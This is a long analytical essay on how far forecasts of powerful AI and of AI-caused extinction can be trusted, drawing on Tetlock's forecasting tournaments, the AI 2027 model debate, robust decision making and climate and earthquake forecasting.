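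Even a lot of data would not necessarily make up for the missing theory. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a curve that researchers fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to estimate the chance of an attack that kills everyone. The result is 3 in a billion over fifty years, which titotal tells readers not to take seriously. The death tolls in the data span a factor of about a thousand, and the extension covers another factor of ten million. If the curve bent down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller.

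That leaves subjective probability, which this report calls a judgemental estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's intuition must itself draw on past cases or a theory, so a forecaster who has neither only hides this by giving a number. They point out that participants' estimates in one forecasting tournament still differed by a factor of 100 or more after months of discussion.

How researchers ask the question can matter even more. titotal cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates gave a median probability of 2 per cent for extinction by AI before 2100. When the researchers gave the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The respondents were members of the public, and experienced forecasters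 might be harder to sway, but it is hard to believe either figure measured a stable opinion.

### Why a track record hardly tests small probabilities

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate might ask people to trust it because she has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that he says 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

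F is obviously better, but we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that her logarithmic score would be better than his. That score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. With the Brier score, we would need about a trillion forecasts.

The numbers are so large because F and G disagree about only one event in a hundred, and even then their scores hardly differ. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1 per cent. It usually doesn't happen, and then F scores −0.001 and G scores −0.01. If it does happen, G scores better because he gave it a higher probability.

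Averaged over all events, F's advantage is about 0.000025 per forecast. Luck changes the score on a single forecast by about 0.3, and the average score over N forecasts by about 0.3/√N. For the effect of luck on the average to be as small as F's advantage, N must be about (0.3/0.000025)², or 144 million. The Brier score would require even more forecasts because it squares errors, and the square of an error below 0.01 is less than 0.0001.

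The result depends partly on Narayanan and Kapoor's choice to have F and G forecast different events, so luck affects each separately. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule.

A test that asked only about rare events would be quicker still. Suppose G gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1 per cent were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the result would already count against G's estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling this kind of overestimation undetectable. They are right that ordinary track records don't detect it, since few forecasters have answered hundreds of questions about very unlikely events. Even a forecaster who did well on such questions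 about earthquakes and shipwrecks might know nothing about AI.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens. If she thinks 1 per cent and one in a million are equally likely to be the right probability, her best answer is the average, about 0.5 per cent, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. This is a fair warning against reading 0.5 per cent as a measurement. But the average is also the right number for calculating the expected loss, so reporting it isn't a mistake.

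### From extinction to dates

Not all of this applies to forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Forecasters can draw on measured trends and the histories of other technologies, even though nobody has seen the final step before. They usually give probabilities like 20 or 60 per cent, and ordinary scoring can tell good forecasters from bad ones in that range. The scoring problem returns only for forecasts like "less than 1 per cent by 2030". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, is some evidence of skill at predicting later ones.

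Forecasts of dates lack a theory just as forecasts of extinction do, since nobody can derive what a model will be able to do from a given amount of computation. The dates also depend on how the event is defined. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defines parity as matching graduate students on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters chose exams because everyone can agree on who passed. A question about most intellectual work would matter more, but people could argue for years about whether machines had reached parity.

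### Probabilities, reassurance and public reasons

Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in words such as Narayanan and Kapoor's "negligible", which different readers take to mean very different things. Narayanan and Kapoor also use numbers themselves. They remark that a 15 per cent chance of doom is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which puts the limit for an optimist near 0.015 per cent.

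Hickman also thinks changes in a probability are informative. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave Russia a 34 per cent chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45 per cent by late January and 70 per cent by 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. Similarly, two people who disagree about AI could find out what they disagree about by saying how much a major AI-assisted cyberattack would change their estimates.

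This is a good defence of stating probabilities, but it doesn't show that the probability of extinction is accurate enough to guide policy. The Ukraine forecasters could follow troop movements, and they learned within weeks whether they were right. Hickman expects evidence about AI to accumulate too, and to show whose view has predicted events best. That evidence would be more useful for judging the pace of progress than for judging whether people will keep control of the resulting AI.

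Some readers of AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, objected that unreliable forecasts can't justify reassurance any more than alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is unclear how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but one reader asked whether the policies should also have to work if the risk were high. Another pointed out that a government can't avoid judging the risk by saying it is uncertain, because when precautions conflict, choosing between them implies a view of which danger is more likely.

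Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their case rests on legitimacy and doesn't depend on the risk being low. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, it restricts the people who would have used them. It owes those people reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent is not such a reason, even if the forecaster has a good record.

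This seems right, and it is a strong argument against basing laws on surveys that report only an average. But a government can give public reasons without giving a probability. For example, it can publish what a model did in a safety test and explain why that is dangerous. One of the newsletter's readers imagined a spaceship full of aliens landing on Earth. Nobody could calculate the risk, yet most people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the population until it understood them better. Leaving AI companies alone also exposes people to a risk they haven't agreed to, so they can reasonably ask for reasons for that policy too. The demand for public reasons therefore doesn't settle which policy should be the default.

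The probability of extinction also depends on what people do about it. Astronomers can state the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect them. Another reader observed that AI has no such natural baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that works. "Ten per cent" might mean the risk if governments do nothing, or the risk given everything the forecaster expects them to do. A politician who mistakes the second for the first may underestimate the risk of inaction and do too little.

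### Forecasts that change what they describe

Publishing a forecast can also change what people do. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz calls many public predictions "power plays in disguise". In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a conversation about her book of that name, she gives the example of a technology executive who says that everyone will soon use AI for everything. He wants customers to believe him and buy his product, which would make the prediction true. Hiring software can also make its own predictions come true. If many employers use much the same program and it rejects someone everywhere, she stays unemployed, and the company that sells it can claim to have predicted her failure.

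*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) makes a broader charge, that talk of superintelligence comes from science fiction, religious longing and the commercial interests of AI companies. These are good reasons to check the forecasts carefully, but a forecaster with a financial interest may still be right. Véliz tells people to distrust experts who predict where their field is going, but in the same conversation she makes her own prediction, that we are very far from AI that is smarter than humans. She offers little evidence for it beyond the mistakes that current models make.

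Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, made a more specific objection to AI 2027, a detailed story of how AI might develop over the following few years. AI 2027 stressed its authors' forecasting credentials, and she thought this would make readers see the events as more or less inevitable. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with Jessica of the magazine Reboot, she says that a friend in AI safety had found the scenario depressing and discouraging. She compares such forecasts to venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts money that then helps the technology win.

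According to Huang, one author replied that they did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to have that much influence. They planned to publish recommendations later, since these would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. The author also preferred a broad public discussion to a few powerful people making decisions in private. Huang thought the author underrated his influence and should have published the recommendations with the forecast.

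A forecast about human affairs, unlike an astronomer's prediction of the Moon's position, can also change the outcome, which makes it difficult to tell who was right. Jessica mentions the theory that some of Hillary Clinton's supporters stayed at home in 2016 because forecasters had made her victory look certain, though she admits that nobody can show this. A frightening AI forecast might speed up development by attracting investment, or it might persuade governments to slow development down. If governments did so and the catastrophe never came, nobody could say whether the forecast had been wrong or had led governments to prevent the catastrophe.

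Forecasters could reduce the problem by saying which decisions would change the outcome. Huang wanted AI 2027 to do this, and Popper made a similar request when he asked historicists to imagine how their trends might end. AI 2027 does have two endings, one in which humanity dies out and one in which it flourishes. The outcome depends on whether a ten-member committee votes six to four for or against slowing down, and Huang found it bleak that two people should decide the future of the species.

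## The case for trained and tested judgement

Eli Lifland, who helped to write AI 2027, acknowledges that its dates rest partly on intuition. He thinks any serious forecast of powerful AI must rely partly on intuition, because nobody has data on some of the things that matter. Intelligence analysts have a similar problem. They can't work out from a data set whether a government will test a nuclear weapon next year, but they still have to advise the president. Psychologists who have studied such forecasts argue that people should write their intuitions down as probabilities, score them against what happens, and find out what improves the scores.

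Analysts whose forecasts aren't scored mostly learn to avoid their last mistake. Mellers and Horowitz write in *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* that analysts become more likely to report threats after being accused of missing the signs of an attack, as they were after 11 September 2001. If they are instead accused of seeing threats that weren't there, as with Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, they become more likely to dismiss evidence as noise. In Britain, civil servants, diplomats and intelligence staff now make anonymous forecasts in a tournament called Cosmic Bazaar. The government created it to improve its analysis, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*.

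### Tetlock's tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test of political forecasters and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The questions covered subjects such as wars and economic growth, mostly one to five years ahead. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating simple statistical rules. They also did little better in their own fields than experts from other fields did.

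Tetlock denies that his study found experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though people often cite it as proof of this. He promised the experts anonymity and offered them no prize for accuracy, so he learned how well they usually forecast rather than how well they could forecast at their best.

In 2011, IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence, started a tournament to find that out. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the five competing university groups, the Good Judgment Project, and ran experiments inside the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years, which covered 199 questions. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. A question stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could change their answers until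 it closed.

Mellers and colleagues randomly chose some volunteers to receive about 45 minutes of training, which taught them, for example, to look for reference classes and to average several estimates. They also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into five teams of twelve.

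In the second year, untrained volunteers who worked alone had an average Brier score of about 0.23 in the first week of a question, hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. (Mellers and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, so I have halved their figures.) By the last week, when the volunteers had much more news to go on, they scored 0.13. Superforecasters scored about the same in the first week, and 0.04 in the last. The volunteers chose which questions to answer, but superforecasters were still well ahead after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for this.

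*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that, for two years in a row, the top forecasters did not fall back towards the average. If they had simply been lucky in the first year, most of them would have fallen back in the second. It is less clear how much of their success came from talent, because they also had excellent teammates and had been told they were superforecasters.

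Tetlock and Mellers credit training, teamwork and better recruits with gains of roughly 10 per cent each. They attribute the largest gain, a further 35 per cent over a plain average, to better statistical methods of combining forecasts. The project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent on 86 per cent of all question-days. This is strong evidence that people can improve their judgement about events a few months away, but it leaves open whether they can do so for events decades away.

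### Forecasts scored after twenty-five years

Few people have tested this, partly because old long-range forecasts are hard to score. The funder Open Philanthropy found that many are too vague to check, and that the statistics needed for scoring may no longer exist.

Tetlock had asked a few precise long-range questions as a sideline to his main study, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country.

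The table compares their Brier scores with those of an imaginary forecaster who gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change happened. This forecaster is hard to beat because nobody could have known those shares in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Imaginary rival | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
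| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores look very good because most countries did not change, and forecasters get a low score for predicting no change. The comparison with the rival is more informative. The nuclear experts' error was about two-thirds smaller than the rival's at ten years and still half the rival's at twenty-five. On borders, where expertise made no difference, the forecasters' error was about a third smaller than the rival's at ten years and only about an eighth smaller at twenty-five.

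Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear experts did better because the requirements for building a bomb are much better understood than the causes of secession. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

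These three countries account for every nuclear success that the forecasters could have predicted, which is very little evidence of a general skill. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit that the period was calm. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent on average, while the others put it at 13 per cent. If a war had broken out, the experts would have scored worse.

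Still, the study refutes the claim that nobody can ever forecast world politics more than a few years ahead. We can learn less from it about forecasting AI, because the nuclear experts were predicting which countries would repeat something several others had already done. Powerful AI has no such precedent, so forecasting it is more like trying in 1930 to predict when the first atomic bomb would be built.

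### Turning an intuition into a probability

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists habits that correlated with accuracy in the tournament. Together, these habits form a procedure in which a forecaster splits the question into parts, starts from a base rate (how often similar things have happened before), and adjusts for what is unusual about the case. She then combines her answer with other people's, revises it as news comes in, and scores it when the result is known.

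Suppose the question is whether an AI system will score above 80 per cent on a new programming benchmark by the end of next year. The best score today is 55 per cent. All the numbers in this example are invented.

She splits the question in two. A company has to build a model that can score above 80, and the benchmark's organisers have to test it and publish the result before the deadline.

For the first part, she finds twenty older benchmarks on which the best score was once about 55. On twelve of them, the best score passed 80 within the same amount of time, so her base rate is 60 per cent, or odds of 3 to 2.

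Then she considers what is special about this benchmark, which is that the best score has just risen by 15 points in three months. She thinks such a jump is twice as likely on benchmarks that will soon pass 80 as on those that won't, so by Bayes' rule she doubles her odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. She thinks the organisers have a 90 per cent chance of publishing in time, so her answer is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68 per cent.

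Four colleagues working separately say 55, 60, 70 and 72 per cent, and the average of all five forecasts is 65. In a 2015 talk at the Long Now Foundation, Tetlock recommended moving such averages further from 50 per cent. Each person stays cautious because they have only some of the evidence, but together they have more. One method is to raise the odds to a power. Odds of 65 to 35 are about 1.86, and 1.86 to the power of 1.5 is about 2.5, which is a probability of 72 per cent. She should choose the power by checking what would have worked best on past questions.

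The group's Brier score will be about 0.08 if a system passes 80 in time and 0.52 if none does. One result is little evidence, but after fifty such questions she could tell whether she tends to give too much weight to recent jumps.

She doubled the odds purely on intuition, but anyone can now see how much her own answer depends on that choice. It would be 54 per cent instead of 68 if she had treated the jump as uninformative, and 77 if she had multiplied the odds by four.

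Long-range forecasts need an additional check, because people tend to underestimate how risk accumulates over time. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over twenty-five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. In the 25-year study, people who started at 10 per cent or more usually raised their later estimates by less than this formula implies. The nuclear experts came closest to matching it. The formula assumes a constant risk, which is unlikely for powerful AI, but a forecaster who departs from it should be able to explain why.

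### When to trust an intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but mostly didn't. They concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only if their environment is regular enough to contain useful clues and they have long practice with quick, clear feedback.

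Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found that they were responding to real symptoms, some of which had not yet appeared in medical textbooks or journals. Stock pickers also get plenty of practice, but share prices already reflect any useful public clue.

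A wrong intuition feels the same as a right one, so people can't tell from their confidence whether an intuition is right. Skill at one task also doesn't necessarily extend to a similar one. For instance, weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail.

Forecasting next year's benchmark scores meets both conditions fairly well. Average scores have improved quite regularly, and a forecaster can make dozens of predictions a year and learn within months which were wrong. Scores on individual tests have been less regular, as Owen's extrapolations showed, and a new training method could change the pace of progress before anyone has much practice predicting its effects. Even so, someone with a good record on these questions deserves some trust on the next one.

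Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive don't meet the feedback condition at all. Nobody has forecast the date and then learned that they were right, and once it arrives there will be no second chance to practise. These forecasts may also fail the regularity condition, if powerful AI depends on a new idea. An AI researcher who has run hundreds of experiments may have excellent intuitions about which experiment will work next, but those intuitions have never been tested on a question about 2040.

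Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting was impossible. They asked readers to imagine how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. The nuclear forecasts suggest that they went too far, since some things develop similarly under many different leaders. They also wrote about intuitions that come to mind unprompted, whereas good forecasters in the tournaments worked through base rates and argued with their teammates. Someone who does the same for powerful AI will probably reason better than someone who just names a year, but we can't measure how much better. Months of careful discussion may not bring people's forecasts closer together either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that it didn't for specialists and superforecasters.

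### Should forecasters publish models that contain guesses?

Lifland defended the model behind AI 2027's dates in an online discussion with a critic who had rerun its code. The critic complained that its inputs came from intuitions that nobody else could reproduce. Lifland replied with an argument in four steps and asked which one the critic rejected:

1. It is important to forecast when powerful AI will arrive.
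2. A forecast that takes account of every significant factor needs intuitive estimates of several important quantities.
3. It is still important to try and to publish the results, because this improves public understanding and shows the forecaster's reasoning more clearly than a vague justification without a model would.
4. Publishing models like the one behind AI 2027 is therefore good and important.

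The critic accepted publishing such models but objected to how Lifland's group had presented this one. In his tests, two assumptions about accelerating progress almost entirely determined the date. He thought the group should have stated these assumptions at the front instead of leaving readers to find them in the appendices. He also thought it should have published a sensitivity analysis, which shows how far the date moves when the assumptions are changed one at a time.

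Lifland agreed that a more rigorous model would have been better, but he said it would have taken much longer and probably led to similar conclusions about how plausible powerful AI was by 2027. The critic answered that his own tests suggested otherwise. The critic's argument is stronger. In his third step, Lifland justifies publishing guesses on the grounds that readers can then see the reasoning, but they can't see it properly without knowing which guesses produce the result. Varying two assumptions also takes far less work than building a new model.

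Another participant rejected the third step, arguing that successful forecasts of ordinary events don't show that anyone's intuitions about something so unprecedented are accurate enough to support a single median date. He thought forecasters should give a range of probabilities instead. Lifland accepted that nobody could determine the model's inputs precisely, but he still thought the model was valuable because it gave people a new framework for thinking about the question.

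The critic also used a comparison with climate science to object that AI 2027 had justified its accelerating trend partly by analogy with people, who are not language models. He asked readers to imagine climate researchers who assumed that carbon would suddenly do at least twice as much damage in 2028, because they thought something like that might be happening on Jupiter. Lifland replied that climate is easier to model from data, and that even climate scientists seem to disagree about some inputs for reasons that aren't purely quantitative.

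Lifland is right that using judgement doesn't make a model unscientific. But climate scientists start from physical laws and check their models against more than a century of temperature records. They need judgement mainly where the physics is uncertain, such as how clouds will respond to warming. In the AI 2027 model, judgement decided whether progress would accelerate at all, which matters far more to the date. The comparison is a good reason to label that assumption clearly, but Jupiter is an unfair example because people are at least a known case of general intelligence.

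A technology forecaster with over a decade of experience offered a different defence. He ranked AI 2027 in the top 1 per cent of such reports, including ones that executives buy for 5,000 dollars, but said that people who just believe these reports' conclusions tend to regret it. He thought a simple model was valuable because people can change its assumptions and find out where they disagree. Fitting a model more closely to the available data, he thought, could make it less useful for this than a good set of clearly marked assumptions.

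This is a good reason to build such models, but it applies best to readers who change the inputs, and most people never open the code. One participant worried that readers would see pages of impressive numbers and decide that they couldn't argue with serious research. Lifland shared the concern and said he had tried to make clear how rough the model was. He also pointed out that its results included at least a 10 per cent chance that superintelligent AI would not arrive until after 2100, though few readers will have learned that from a scenario called AI 2027.

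## The case for planning under deep uncertainty without one forecast

A minister who has read AI 2027 and its caveats still has to decide what to do about AI this year. She could pay for a laboratory that tests new models, require companies to get a licence before they train large ones, or do nothing for now. If she waits for forecasters to agree on when powerful AI will arrive, it may arrive first. Some policy analysts think she can decide without that agreement, by looking for a policy that would turn out tolerably well whether powerful AI comes in 2030, in 2060 or never.

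### From Knight and Keynes to RAND

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer that covers a thousand similar houses against fire faces risk, while someone who starts a new kind of business faces uncertainty because there are no similar businesses to count. John Maynard Keynes made much the same distinction in 1937. His examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention, but not roulette. He wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had done a calculation.

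The current term, "deep uncertainty", comes from climate policy. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) took it from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow and defined it themselves in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. AI policy meets all three conditions. Experts disagree about whether powerful AI needs a new idea, and they predict very different dates for its arrival. Even people who agreed on the date might disagree about whether they wanted machines to do most office work.

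Lempert, Popper and Bankes were all at RAND, where Gordon and Helmer had polled their experts forty years earlier. Lempert and Popper recall that in the early 1990s they were struggling separately with problems such as climate change and the move from communism to markets in eastern Europe. Bankes, a computer scientist, wanted to know how an imperfect model could inform decisions, particularly about future wars.

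### How robust decision making works

Analysts usually make a forecast and then find the policy that would do best if it came true. In robust decision making, they start with the policies and look for futures in which each one would do badly.

Analysts begin by listing what the government could do, what it can't control, how people will judge the results, and how these might be related. In their 2003 study, Lempert and colleagues did this for economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. A group of RAND experts stood in for the people who argue about such policies, and the team judged results by four sets of values.

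Next, a computer generates hundreds to millions of futures by varying the uncertain quantities. Lempert and colleagues explain the reason with a story from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmissions, and another thought three hours would be a long day's work. Some of them were right, but nobody in 1893 could have known which. An analyst who keeps all 74 predictions is more likely to include something like the real future than one who picks a favourite. Lempert and colleagues keep any future they can't rule out with current information, because they consider it worse to leave out an important future than to include an impossible one.

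The analysts then pick a promising policy and have the computer search for futures in which it fails. If the computer finds one, they revise the policy and search again. This search for failures resembles Karl Popper's advice to test a theory by trying to refute it.

In the 2003 study, no fixed policy did well across the whole range of futures. The team eventually found a policy that set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted its efforts every year to reach them, as long as the cost stayed within a limit, which Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) call a safety valve in *Shaping the Future*. The team then asked its group of experts to imagine surprises, added these to the model and tested the policy against them. The policy still failed in a few futures, and the team described these so that a government could decide whether to bet that they would not happen.

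Finally, the analysts choose what Lempert's colleague James Dewar called signposts, meaning observations that would give planners reason to change the plan. The minister might fund the testing laboratory now and plan to require licences once an AI model can complete a month-long software project by itself.

### Choosing a policy by its largest regret

A small example shows how analysts can compare policies without probabilities. Suppose AI progress might level off, continue at its recent pace, or speed up. A minister can wait, prepare (by paying for testing, monitoring and emergency plans), or restrict the training of large models. The costs below are invented and include the benefits people would miss.

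The regret of a policy in a given future is the difference between its cost and the cost of the policy that would have been best there:

regret(policy, future) = cost(policy, future) − lowest cost of any policy in that future

For example, if AI progress speeds up, waiting costs 100 and restricting costs 30, so a minister who waited would have a regret of 70. The table gives each cost with the regret in brackets.

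| Policy | Plateau | Trend | Faster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (25) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Prepare | 5 (5) | 15 (0) | 50 (20) | 20 |
| Restrict | 30 (30) | 25 (10) | 30 (0) | 30 |

The statistician L. J. Savage suggested that people who are vague about probabilities could choose the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest. By this rule, the minister should prepare. Lempert and colleagues apply the rule more loosely, looking for policies whose regret stays small in most futures and under several sets of values.

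The answer depends on the costs. If preparing would cost 70 in the fast future instead of 50, its regret there would be 40, and the minister should restrict. The recommendation changes at a cost of 60. Two advisers could therefore agree that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive and still recommend different policies, because one thinks a testing laboratory would help little if AI improved very quickly.

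Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt both figures in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers directed and checked. They favour strengthening governments' technical expertise and ability to evaluate AI systems, whatever the timeline. But they warn that many preparations might not mature in time if powerful AI arrived within a few years, which would make 70 more realistic than 50. They also describe hard-to-measure costs of regulation, such as the advantage it gives large companies and the inventions it deters people from pursuing, so the 30 for restricting could easily be too low.

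Arguing about policies instead of dates is still an improvement, because governments have regulated other technologies and can study what happened, whereas nobody has seen powerful AI arrive. But evidence from past regulation is weakest for a future in which AI advances quickly, and the choice between preparing and restricting depends most on the downsides in that future.

### Climate scenarios without probabilities

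Climate scientists have tried presenting a range of futures without saying how likely each one is. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions over the coming century and gave none of them a probability. The following year it projected warming of between 1.4 and 5.8 degrees Celsius by 2100. Readers couldn't tell whether 5.8 degrees was about as likely as 3 degrees or extremely unlikely.

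The climatologist Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* in 2001 that the emissions scenarios came without probabilities. Policymakers need to know how likely a danger is to decide how much to spend on avoiding it, and he thought they would make up their own probabilities if the experts refused to provide any. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to produce the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet. They argued that scientists shouldn't treat such choices like measured frequencies in nature, and that attaching probabilities to the scenarios could hide how little anyone knew.

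Later events mostly supported Schneider. Readers still assumed probabilities when researchers left them out, and many treated an extreme case as the likely one. In 2011 researchers published RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario meant to explore the upper end of what might happen without climate policies. Many scientists and journalists then called it "business as usual", as if it were the expected result of doing nothing more. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that such emissions would require coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century. They thought existing policies were more likely to lead to about 3 degrees of warming than to the nearly 5 degrees in the high scenario, and they asked researchers to say how likely their scenarios were.

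Grübler and Nakicenovic were still right that nobody can measure the probability of a political decision. Climate scientists can work around this because physics tells them roughly how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause. Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. After they adjusted for the difference between assumed and actual emissions, 14 of the projections matched the observed temperatures. AI researchers have no tested formula for getting from computation to powerful AI or its effects on society. An AI scenario is therefore uncertain even after someone has specified what companies and governments will do.

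### Earthquake rates and expert weights

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, or roughly every 22 years. In 1985 the US Geological Survey expected the next one in about 1988 and gave a 95 per cent chance that it would come before 1993. It came in 2004, so a record of six similar earthquakes on the same stretch of fault had not been enough to get the date right within a decade.

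Seismologists now mostly forecast rates. In 2015 the US Geological Survey estimated a 7 per cent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more somewhere in California in the next thirty years. Engineers can use such estimates to decide how strong a bridge should be without knowing when an earthquake will come. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, so a region with ten magnitude 5 earthquakes a year should have about one of magnitude 6 a year and one of magnitude 7 a decade. Forecasters can rely on this pattern and test their methods on the frequent small earthquakes. Nobody has a comparable record of smaller events for forecasting the arrival of powerful AI. Researchers could count minor AI accidents, but they don't know whether large accidents would have the same causes.

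When data are scarce, risk analysts often ask experts, and the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to decide how much weight each expert's answers should get. Each expert first answers test questions in the same field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. Over twenty questions, about two true values should fall outside an expert's ranges, and an expert who misses ten gets almost no weight. Among experts who miss about as often as they should, those with narrower ranges get more weight, because anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide ranges.

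Analysts have used Cooke's method to study nuclear reactor accidents, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. It addresses much of Sackman's complaint about the Delphi studies, because an outsider can see why one expert got more weight than another. Forecasters could try it with AI, using test questions about next year's benchmark scores. But the test questions have to resemble the question being forecast. An ice-sheet expert might answer questions about recent ice loss before estimating ice loss in 2100, and both concern the same process. Next year's benchmark scores and the date of powerful AI may not be so closely connected.

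### What a range of medians means

A forecaster can give a range of probabilities instead of a single one or none at all. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 why a range might describe people's beliefs better. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think the chance of black is below a third. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think it is above a third. No single probability explains both choices, but they make sense if people treat the chance of black as anywhere from 0 to two-thirds and are cautious about bets that depend on it.

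In an online discussion with Lifland, Anthony DiGiovanni wanted forecasters to give a range of probabilities. He described a forecaster who hesitates between 40 and 50 when estimating a median. If she has no reason to prefer either number, or her reasons on each side don't settle the matter, he thinks she should report the whole range from 40 to 50.

This is different from having a wide distribution. A forecaster can spread her probabilities over a century and still claim that the median is exactly 2036. DiGiovanni objects to the exactness. Another forecaster might say that her median for powerful AI lies anywhere from 2032 to 2045. She is then committed to thinking that it will more likely than not arrive by 2045, and that it probably won't arrive by 2031. She can't say whether it is more likely than not to arrive by 2038, because some of the distributions she accepts put the probability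 above one half and others put it below.

Another participant objected that DiGiovanni was really arguing against assigning probabilities to unprecedented events at all. This participant said that forecasters had done reasonably well on increasingly unprecedented events. DiGiovanni agreed that events can be more or less unprecedented and said that the range should be wider for the more unprecedented ones. He didn't think every estimate was reasonable, since he trusted his sense, from studying the subject, that a median of 2060 was too late.

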